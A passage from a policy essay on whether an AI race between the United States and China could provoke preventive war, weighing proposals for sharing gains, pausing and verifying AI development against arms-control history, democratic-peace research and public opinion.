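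Suppose, purely for illustration, that two states divide something worth 1 a year. Each later year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so all the years together are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the lagging state goes to war today, it has a 50% chance of taking the whole 10, so war is worth 5 to it, minus its losses from the fighting.

Suppose the laggard's rival is certain to win the race next year and can take everything from then on. Both would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, to a war. But the laggard knows that its rival would stop sharing next year, so the most the rival can credibly offer is all of this year's benefits, worth 1. War would give the laggard 5 minus its losses from fighting, so it fights rather than accept 1 if those losses are less than 4.

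Suppose the rival has only an even chance of winning, and the two otherwise keep splitting the stake equally. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 3.25 to the laggard, which fights only if war costs it less than 1.75.

| Chance that the rival wins a decisive advantage next year | Most that peace can be worth to the laggard | The laggard fights if war costs it less than |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1 | 4 |
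| **50%** | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| **11%** | 5 | 0 |

If a country that develops superintelligence alone has about an 11% chance or less of getting a decisive advantage, the laggard wouldn't fight even if war did no damage. Delaney thinks the chance is more than 50%. A reader who had spent time on the question replied that it is below 10%, mainly because it is so hard to disable an enemy's nuclear forces. With these payoffs, a laggard that agrees with Delaney might have a strong reason for a preventive war, but one that agrees with the reader has none, even if it is certain to lose the race.

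The laggard may well lose more than 10, the value of the whole stake, in a nuclear war. In that case it prefers giving in to fighting, even if its rival is certain to win, though it might still try sabotage or limited strikes if it expected to lose much less that way. A leader that knows the laggard will never fight doesn't need to offer it anything, so peace on these terms isn't a negotiated settlement.

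### Sharing the prize before anyone has won it

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that countries agree to share the gains from advanced AI before anyone knows who will win. If two countries are evenly matched in a winner-take-all race, each has an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Most governments would prefer half for certain. Countries have to agree early, because one that is already confident of winning has no reason to insure itself against losing.

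A sharing deal also makes a pause easier to agree on, because it lowers the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' formula. But this works only if the countries believe the promise, and a winner who promised to share half can still keep everything.

The leading state could get around this by handing over part of the prize before the race ends. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength if this saves it from attack. European powers had a similar practice called "compensation", in which a state that had won territory let its rivals make gains of their own. An American government could, for example, let China have more advanced chips or place jointly owned data centres on neutral soil. Either would reduce the American lead, which people who want to negotiate from strength are trying to preserve.

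Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI system, so that it refuses to help its own country overpower others. The system would then restrain its owner even after every outside restraint had gone. But the rival would have to know how the developers trained the system and that nobody had secretly retrained it, which would require inspecting its competitor's most sensitive project.

### Slowing the shift

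If the speed of the shift causes war, slower progress should help prevent it. Suppose that war reduces the laggard's payoff by 2 for the same two states. When its rival is certain to win next year, war is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and peace at most 1, so the laggard fights. In the next table, the rival takes four years instead of one to reach the same complete dominance. The laggard can still threaten war along the way, so peace next year must be worth at least as much to it as war next year.

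| Year | Rival's chance of winning a war | War is worth to the laggard | Peace can be worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 3.0 | 1 + 0.9 × 2.3 = 3.07 |
| **2** | 57% | 2.3 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 |
| **3** | 65% | 1.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54 |
| **4** | 74% | 0.6 | 1 |
| **5** | 100% | −2.0 | 0 |

If power shifts slowly enough, the laggard never reaches a year in which it prefers war. It loses only a little strength each year, so its rival can keep the peace by giving it most of each year's stake. But the laggard still ends up with nothing. A slower shift removes the motive for war without preventing domination, so the laggard has reason to ask for limits as well as time.

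It also matters whether the laggard can see the shift coming. In work summarised by Coe and Vaynman, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that war happens when a rival's decision to build a weapon is hidden. If a state can observe that decision perfectly, it can threaten certain punishment, and the rival doesn't build the weapon. Delaney is less sure that openness is always good, because a country may become more frightened when it learns how far ahead its rival is.

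### Three proposals for limits

A government that agrees to limit AI training is promising not to win yet, rather than to share its winnings afterwards. If it cheats and its rival finds out in time, the rival can still respond with its economy, AI industry and army.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have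 covered it.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 would have to run continuously for two years to reach the banned level. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms and use interviews and whistleblowers to check for secret work.

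MacAskill (2026) proposes a much lighter arrangement in *Idea*. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for a month once a panel of experts declared that an intelligence explosion had begun. Countries that verifiably paused as well could send delegates to draft treaties on AI and the problems it was about to cause. He wants the threshold set early enough that other states' threats still matter. One objection is that the United States could soon ignore whatever it had signed. He replies that it might honour the treaties anyway, or that the parties could agree to do all further development together. The second answer is better because it doesn't depend on the winner's goodwill.

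The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on both sides' AI capability, and pause for about ten years once AI matches the best human minds.

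Plan A deals with the shift in power more directly than the other two. Besides keeping the ceiling equal, it confines the growth that AI produces to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, and America could then crush China without breaking the rules on AI.

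| | What states reveal | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues** | The location and use of nearly all AI chips, and the work of AI researchers | Sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project |
| **MacAskill** | Proof that they have stopped frontier development for a month | No seat at the convention, and for later treaties whatever the delegates agree |
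| **AI Futures Project** | The location of nearly all AI chips, and continuous audits inside data centres | The other side finds out and can stop complying |

The last column is the weak one, because Alexander describes at length how each side would discover cheating but says little about what it would then do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on Plan A, objects that the plan has detailed monitoring but no procedures for making decisions. Friedman goes further in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that monitoring can establish that a state has broken a rule, but can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also disputes that the system would be "trustless", since each side would have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the other side's declarations.

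Friedman is right that monitoring doesn't create a motive to pause, but it does protect one that already exists. In a trust dilemma, a government needs only to know that its rival is still pausing to keep pausing itself. If a shift in power makes one side prefer racing, good monitoring gives the other side notice, which may gain it a few months.

Past agreements suggest that governments don't always use such notice. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process. A government that had slowed its own companies for a treaty would find it awkward to announce that the treaty had failed.

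A party might also leave legally, at a time it chooses. *Article VI*, part of a related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, addresses a country that joins, builds up a chip industry under the treaty's protection and then withdraws. It proposes restricting sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them.

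Alexander expects any deal to break down eventually. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme after only a few years. Plan A proposes solving the safety problem quickly, while the deal still holds. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them, which should give the two governments enough time. That estimate assumes that nobody finds a much more efficient way to train AI in the meantime.

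### Inspection can help an attacker

All three proposals require states to let a rival see something. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the full argument about inspection that Katzke and Futerman borrow. Building weapons is expensive, so two rivals who expect an arms race to leave them no better off should agree to skip it. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so that fear, the usual explanation, doesn't by itself explain why rivals fail to agree.

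States refuse inspections because inspectors who check that a base has no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Any deal therefore has to be transparent enough to expose cheating and secure enough that the inspecting side isn't tempted to exploit what it learns. Rivals can reach a deal only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman work out how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose that a secret programme has a probability λ of succeeding within a year, and that if it doesn't succeed the other side has a probability τ of detecting it. S is what the deal saves the two sides together, which is the most that one of them can offer the other for complying. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who gets caught, and k is what it costs to cheat. If next year counts 0.9 times as much as this one, the deal can deter cheating when:

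> 0.9 × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ 0.9 × λ × G − k

The left side is the reward the cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. If the secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in a year, the monitors need only a 16% chance of catching it. If it has a 30% chance and nothing else changes, they need a 78% chance. An agreement on a fast-moving technology therefore needs much closer inspection, which exposes more to the inspectors.

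If inspections revealed any cheating as soon as it began, and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A state that saw its rival start to cheat would be no worse off than if there had been no deal, and until then both would have saved the cost of an arms race. This is encouraging for AI, where the temptation to cheat is extremely strong. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on what else inspectors would learn while checking for cheating.

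Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow it. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspectors.

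Other historians put more weight on what the negotiators wanted. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared such challenges could lead to war between them. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains which weapons rivals can limit better than it explains why they negotiate. The motive Cameron describes has a parallel in AI. Scher and colleagues' draft puts the United States and China in charge of an agreement that would keep everyone else from building superintelligence. That might appeal to both governments even if they worried little about losing control of superintelligence.

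### Three tests from the Cold War

In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control the production of nuclear material and inspect every country. No state could veto punishment for a breach. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections later, and the talks failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

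This failure fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since the Soviet Union was a closed society with much to hide from foreign inspectors. It fits Fearon's equally well, because Moscow would have had to stop its own project and reveal its mines and factories while the United States, the only nuclear power, kept its weapons. The Soviets would have had to trust the Americans to disarm later. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, Fearon writes, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more. If a treaty on AI requires China to open its data centres before the United States gives up anything, Beijing will have the same objection.

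The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons and has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its companies' trade secrets and its work on defences against biological attack.

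Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states would not agree to ban biological weapons, because the weapons are easy to hide and inspections would reveal too much. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention anyway. The theory does better if it is judged by whether the treaty restrained anyone who wanted to cheat. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and lost little by signing, and the treaty didn't restrain the Soviet Union in practice.

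The US-Soviet agreements of the same year worked much better. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite, without inspectors on the ground, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman contrast this success with an earlier proposal for a freeze, which failed because each side could see less of what the other was doing. Motives also mattered. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration wanted the ABM Treaty to reduce arms, make war less likely and gain an advantage.

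A breach of these agreements could also do only limited damage. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, and could do so safely because one radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

The 1972 agreements also failed to limit warheads. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads on each missile, and both countries put more warheads on each one. A cap on data centres would give AI developers a similar incentive to get more out of every chip.

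### How much of AI can a rival see?

AI resembles missile silos in some respects and biological weapons in others, so a treaty's prospects depend on which part of AI it limits:

| What the treaty limits | What the other side has to see | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **The number and size of data centres** | Buildings, power supply, deliveries of chips | Missile silos |
| **The training runs inside them** | What the chips are doing | Plants that make nuclear material |
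| **Research into better algorithms** | What people are working on | Biological weapons |

Data centres are the easy part to monitor, because other states can observe the largest ones from outside. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, adds that suppliers can withhold computing power and that inspectors can measure it. A treaty that only stopped the construction of very large data centres could work without inspectors, as the 1972 agreements did. However, both countries already have enough chips to train dangerous systems, so such a treaty would not amount to a pause.

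A deal to limit training requires each side to know what happens inside the other's data centres. Coe and Vaynman consider plants that produce nuclear material fairly easy to inspect because they are large, few and slow, and large data centres share the first two features. But a single data centre may hold model weights (the files that make up a trained AI), a company's trade secrets and work for an intelligence agency. An inspector who copied the weights could wipe out the leader's advantage in a day. Scher and colleagues admit that verification might leak sensitive information.

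Inspections pose different risks to the United States and China. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, inspectors do less harm where the press is free and civilian firms own the sites, because there is less left to reveal. By that measure, the United States has less to fear from inspectors than China does, but it also has better models, so a rival has more to steal.

Inspecting research is harder still. A new algorithm may begin as an idea in a few people's heads, and a small team can test it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor research, and whistleblowers need a safe place to report what they know. AI in weapons is also hard to inspect. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, because inspectors would have to examine the weapons themselves.

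Progress in algorithms also makes verification harder. Each year, developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability, and Alexander accepts that verification becomes impossible once a dangerous system needs only the hardware of a university laboratory. A government that waits for better evidence of the danger may therefore be unable to verify the agreement it wants.

Better equipment would help most with inspecting training runs, if it could confirm what kind of work a chip was doing without revealing the data or the model. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A's data centres to take one or two years to prepare. Scher and colleagues would start without it by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, the kind of inspection that exposes the most information.

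## Does public aversion to war restrain leaders?

In a democracy, voters might give the government the motive to pause that inspectors can't. The argument goes like this:

1. Ordinary citizens bear most of the costs of a war between great powers.
2. They can remove a leader who starts one.
3. Leaders know this and act accordingly.
4. So a leader who thinks that a race for superintelligence might end in war will prefer to negotiate a limit.

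Political scientists have studied for decades whether citizens keep their leaders out of wars, but they have done far less research on whether citizens would connect a war with an AI race.

### From Kant to the democratic peace

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant made the basic argument that if a state needs its citizens' consent to go to war, they will hesitate, because they will have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. He thought a monarch who treats the state as his property gives up nothing, not even his hunts and banquets, and may start a war for trivial reasons.

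Most studies find that democracies almost never go to war with each other but fight autocracies fairly often, a pattern researchers call the democratic peace. Public aversion to war can't explain this pattern alone, because it would make democracies fight less than other states regardless of the opponent. The pattern also gives no direct reason to expect peace between the United States and China, since China is an autocracy.

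*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) offers an explanation that doesn't require democratic leaders to be more peace-loving than dictators. The explanation depends on how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. For example, a leader might have $1 billion to either spend on winning a war or hand out to supporters, each of whom values victory at $1,000. A dictator who relies on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $1 million. They would rather have the money than the victory, so he saves it for them and fights with what is left. If a president relies on 50 million voters, each would get only $20 and would rather win, so the president spends the money on the war.

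Democratic leaders therefore try harder once a war has begun. They also choose their wars more carefully, because they are more likely to lose office after a defeat. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win. Democracies rarely fight each other, because each would be a difficult target.

This is a weaker restraint than Kant's. As long as China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, no president could expect to win a war against it in a way voters would recognise, so the theory predicts caution. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the reason for caution, because its holder could be sure of winning. The theory also suggests that a president who thinks voters would treat second place in AI as a defeat has the same reason to put everything into the race as he would into a war.

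### Do democracies attack a rival's weapons programme?

The closest historical parallel to an attack on a rival's AI project is an attack on its weapons programme. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. He finds that declining authoritarian great powers have often preferred to attack the state that was overtaking them, while declining democracies have looked for alternatives to war.

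*Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) describes Schweller's explanation as partly about costs and partly about morality. Citizens dislike paying for any war, especially an unprovoked one that a leader can justify only with a forecast. They also think it wrong to kill huge numbers of people because of something a foreign government might do one day. Schweller limits the claim to strong opponents and accepts that public opinion protects weak ones much less.

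A democracy can avoid war in the way Schweller describes and still race, which is a problem for the argument about AI. Instead of going to war, the democracies accommodated democratic rivals, as Britain did with the United States around 1900. Against a rising autocracy, they looked for allies and built up their own strength. In AI, that would mean restricting chip exports to China and building more data centres at home.

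Levy, in *Preventive War*, calls Schweller's claim too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states. He sees a preventive motive in Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, its bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the American wars against Iraq, among other cases. None of those targets could have destroyed the attacker's cities. These cases show that democracies sometimes act on preventive motives, but not that a democracy would attack a nuclear-armed great power.

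The American response to the Soviet atomic bomb is the best test of whether public aversion to war restrains leaders who face a strong opponent. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic programme before it became a threat. Other officers and some academics agreed, but the United States did not attack the Soviet programme.

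Silverstone warns against overstating how much moral scruples kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union. In July 1947 the United States had 13 atomic bombs. During the Berlin crisis a year later, officials discussed a plan to drop about 100, but they had only 50 bombs and 32 aircraft to carry them. An attack would have left the Soviet army free to invade Western Europe, so American leaders had a good practical reason not to launch one.

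The evidence from 1950 is better, since by then the danger was clearer and the Soviet arsenal was growing. NSC-68, the document that set American strategy for the Cold War, predicted that the Soviet stock would grow from 10–20 bombs to 200 by 1954, and that a decisive surprise attack might then be possible. It nevertheless rejected preventive war as "repugnant to many Americans". Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes President Truman calling such wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". The US government thus cited public morality as a reason not to attack a hostile rival, even as that rival approached a capability it feared.

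Fifty years later, the same scruples had very little effect. In October 2002, 77% of the Senate and 69% of the House voted to authorise war against Iraq, which Silverstone classes as preventive because Iraq posed no immediate threat. Many opponents in Congress objected on moral grounds, but nearly all of them were liberals, and many other liberals voted for the war. Most supporters feared that Iraq would help terrorists to attack with weapons of mass destruction. Levy quotes the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that Americans support really bold action only out of "great anger or great fright", and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had produced both.

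A leader may not need public support for a short operation. Historically, governments planned preventive attacks in secret, and the American diplomat George Kennan thought that democracies couldn't launch them because too many people had to take part in the decision. But in June 2025 American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites without a vote in Congress, and in a CNN poll taken just afterwards, 56% of Americans disapproved. A cyberattack on a data centre would be even easier to hide from voters. If a leader persuades himself that a strike will stay limited, as Katzke and Futerman fear, public opinion may matter only after he has made the dangerous decision.

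Levy adds a reason for restraint that has nothing to do with morality. A politician who starts a preventive war faces the political backlash at once, but the harm from letting a rival grow may fall on a successor, and elections encourage leaders to think short-term. This incentive restrains leaders when power shifts slowly. If an intelligence explosion could give a rival a decisive lead within a year, a president who waited might well still be in office when the harm came.

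### What people choose in surveys

Historical cases differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of public opinion. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly assigned groups the same story with one detail changed. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) told people in Britain and the United States that a country was about to build its first nuclear bomb, and asked whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy, and others that it wasn't.

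| Support for an attack | The country is not a democracy | The country is a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| **British respondents** | 34% | 21% |
| **American respondents** | 53% | 42% |

China belongs in the first column, where just over half of the Americans supported bombing. Tomz and Weeks also found that people were more willing to spare a democracy mainly because they saw it as less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. Their expectations about the losses from an attack, or its chance of success, explained little of the difference. Kant expected citizens to weigh what they would lose in a war, but in this experiment their view of the rival mattered more.

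The country in the experiment's scenario didn't have a nuclear bomb yet, so respondents had little reason to fear retaliation against their own cities. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to public opinion about attacking a weak state, but a poor guide to public opinion about attacking China.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) examined what Americans would support once a war had started. Respondents read about a hypothetical war with Iran that resembled the American war with Japan in 1945. They could continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill about 100,000 civilians. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino report that 56% preferred the nuclear strike. Another group chose between the invasion and conventional bombing that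 would kill the same number of civilians, and 67% preferred the bombing.

In another version of the experiment, the United States could end the war by accepting a settlement that left Ayatollah Khamenei as Iran's spiritual leader. More than 40% of respondents still chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. *When the world's at stake*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, attributes this to a hunger for vengeance, since the strike was no longer necessary to end the war. Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons in wartime, according to *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*, an account from CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre.

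Many of these respondents evidently wanted to avoid casualties, but only American ones, and in a war against Iran the bomb looked like a way to do that. A nuclear strike on China would probably bring one in return, so the same concern for American lives would be a reason to oppose it. Sagan and Valentino's result is therefore strong evidence against a moral taboo but weak evidence about how voters would behave if they were targets themselves. People may also be more willing to support killing in an online survey, where their answers have no consequences.

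### Do leaders pay for a bad war?

Voters' anger over a war restrains a leader only if he expects to suffer for it. Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, doubts that elected leaders are especially accountable to peace-loving publics. Most wars fought by democracies killed a very small share of their own people, and professional soldiers did much of the fighting, so the typical voter lost little. Nationalism also makes people readier to accept losses. Rosato adds that the severity of a punishment matters as well as its likelihood. On that view, autocrats have at least as much to fear from losing a war as elected leaders do, because a defeated dictator may be imprisoned or shot, while a defeated elected leader can retire.

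Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, reply that Rosato's method can't support his conclusions. In theories of the democratic peace, accountability makes war less likely, so a list of accountable leaders who went to war anyway doesn't refute them. They also accuse him of ignoring selection bias. If elected leaders fear defeat, they will avoid wars they are likely to lose, and historians will never see the punishment they would have received. The wars that do occur are mostly ones that looked safe beforehand or that the leader could blame on somebody else, and voters may forgive those.

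This is a good reply to Rosato, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because the theory can be made to fit whether or not a leader is punished. A better test compares leaders who face re-election with leaders who don't. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* does this with a large dataset of international disputes. If the fear of losing office keeps leaders out of conflicts, it should have no effect on a leader who can't run again. The data show more conflicts in a leader's final term, which fits that prediction.

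Donald Trump is in his final term, so he has less reason to care what voters think than a first-term president would. He still has some reason, because his party has to face them in 2028. Depending less on voters also makes it easier for him to sign an unpopular agreement, even if hawkish voters object.

There is also direct testimony that leaders think about elections when making decisions about war. In a 1936 speech quoted by Schweller, the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that he had not campaigned for rearmament against Germany because he could think of nothing that would have made losing the election more certain. Voters who had lived through the First World War were restraining their government, as Kant expected, but they were keeping it out of an arms race that its rival had already begun. Critics have blamed Baldwin for this ever since, and American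 politicians who want to outpace China can draw the same lesson.

### When machines do the fighting

Kant argued that citizens hesitate to go to war because they would have to fight. They might hesitate less if drones and robots fought for them. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, reports survey experiments in which Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops.

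Experiments on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time, show a similar pattern. Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that many Americans disliked such weapons in the abstract, but support rose when he told them that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. The second result suggests that public opposition may not slow an arms race, since rival countries in a race are developing the same weapons.

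Two findings weaken the objection. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that Americans' tolerance for casualties during the Iraq war depended mainly on whether they expected the war to succeed. If that is right, fewer casualties won't make a hopeless war popular. Unmanned weapons may also make it easier to stop a crisis. In war games that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with military officers and other specialists, participants responded less forcefully when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft.

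Automating armies does little to change what voters stand to lose in the worst case, because soldiers would suffer only part of the harm in a war between great powers. China has several hundred nuclear warheads and the United States has thousands, so a full-scale war would endanger civilians in both countries even if neither army sent any humans to the front.

A government can take the early steps of a conflict, such as flying drones into disputed airspace or attacking a rival's power supply, without risking any of its own people, and few voters will pay attention. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's study responded calmly to the loss of a drone, but they might have been less calm about losing a data centre on which their country's security seemed to depend.

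### Who can restrain Xi Jinping?

Since China is the one behind in AI, the peace may depend on what restrains Xi Jinping at least as much as on what restrains an American president. (Offensive realists would skip the question, because they think great powers behave alike whatever their constitution.)

Some autocrats are restrained by colleagues rather than voters. In regimes that Jessica Weeks calls "machines" in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), civilian party officials can remove the leader. They punish recklessness because they have much to lose from a failed war and no professional attachment to the use of force. The Soviet leadership, for example, dismissed Khrushchev in 1964 partly over his handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Weeks finds that machines are about as cautious as democracies in starting conflicts. Regimes in which one man controls appointments, the army and the secret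 police start many more conflicts, because nobody around him can safely object.

In Weeks's classification, China became a machine after Mao Zedong's death. It looks less like one now. Xi had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018, took a third term as party leader in 2022 and has purged many of the generals he had promoted. That leaves fewer people who could remove him for either a disastrous war or a deal with Washington. If Weeks is right, this concentration of power makes war more likely, but it could also make an agreement easier to conclude if Xi wanted one.

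Xi may still care about public opinion, since mass anger can endanger even a regime that holds no elections, but it isn't clear that this would make him more peaceful. In 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss compared five surveys of Chinese citizens and elites and found that their views on foreign policy were more hawkish than dovish, especially among the young. Answers about Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war with the United States, depend heavily on the question. Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li reported in 2023 that 55% of their respondents would support a full-scale war to achieve unification. In a survey that the Carter Center and Emory University published in 2025, 55% agreed that China should not use force over Taiwan under any circumstances. The two surveys differed in sample, date and wording, and people in an authoritarian state may give the answer they think is safe, so neither figure is very reliable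 by itself.

Suong, Desposato and Gartzke (2020), in *How ‘Democratic’ is the Democratic Peace?*, ran experiments like those of Tomz and Weeks in Brazil and China. Once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations approved of an attack, Chinese respondents didn't distinguish between democratic and non-democratic targets. In both countries, UN approval made a larger difference than whether the target was a democracy. The UN would never approve an attack by China or the United States on the other, because each has a veto in the Security Council. Some Chinese citizens might count the lack of approval against a war, but they can't act on it by voting.

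### From fearing war to opposing a race

An American president's fear that war-averse voters would punish him for starting a war with China would give him a reason to negotiate over AI only if he or they thought the AI race could lead to war. Voters would see that connection only if they believed that AI might give one country a decisive advantage, that Chinese leaders believe this too, and that those leaders might fight to prevent it. Specialists dispute each of these beliefs.

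Voters have made a similar connection before. In June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. But they knew what the weapons did, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and had lived with the fear of nuclear war for decades. Voters may find it harder to connect data centres with war, because the buildings look like warehouses and most of what happens inside them has nothing to do with war.

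The AI race also requires much less sacrifice from voters than earlier arms races did. To rearm, Baldwin would have had to tax voters, and to enlarge the army he would have had to enlist their sons. Private companies pay for most of the American AI industry, and building language models doesn't require more soldiers. The sacrifices that Kant thought would make citizens cautious would come only if the race led to war, when it would be too late to vote against the race.

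Voters might not blame the race even then. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau, cited by Schweller, thought that Americans could accept war only as "a natural catastrophe or as the evil deed of another nation". A Chinese attack on American data centres would fit that description, and few people would ask whether Washington had provoked it by trying to gain a decisive lead. A president who understood this would have less to fear from voters over a war that China started than over one he started himself, although the damage could be the same.

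People who do connect AI with war may conclude that their country should race faster. If a strong military deters attack, a lead in AI might look like the safest way to keep the peace, and a president could plausibly tell voters so. An open Chinese threat against American AI projects would make the danger of war obvious, but it would also cause the anger and fright that Brodie described. Voters could be least willing to let their government slow down just when they see that the race is leading toward war.

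## Can public worry about AI push a government to negotiate?

Voters may not connect data centres with war, but many fear AI, and most Americans now tell pollsters that it is developing too fast. That worry could help a president who wants a deal with China, or put pressure on one who doesn't. How much it matters depends on which deals voters would accept and how much they care about AI compared with other issues.

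### Negotiating at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) compares a leader in international talks to someone playing at two tables at once. Foreign governments sit at the first table, and legislators, officials, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the second. A deal has to succeed at both. Putnam calls approval at the second table "ratification". It can be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate, or it can be informal. Trade unions, for example, can in effect reject an austerity programme that their government has negotiated by refusing to cooperate with it. American AI companies could likewise refuse to cooperate with a deal that limits their work.

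A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements its home audience would approve if it could only say yes or no. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose that the United States is six months ahead in AI and is negotiating a pause with China. The United States could stop first and let China catch up part of the way, so they have to settle how much of the lead will remain. China will accept an American lead of three months at most. What American voters will accept depends on what they are afraid of:

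| What worries American voters | Smallest lead they would accept | Deals that both sides would approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing very much** | 4 months | None |
| **AI** | 2 months | A lead of 2 to 3 months |
| **AI, intensely** | 0 months | A lead of 0 to 3 months |
| **China more than AI** | 5 months | None |

Voters compare a deal with what they expect to happen without one. If they fear an unrestrained race, they will accept a smaller lead in AI, but if they fear China, they will insist on a larger one.

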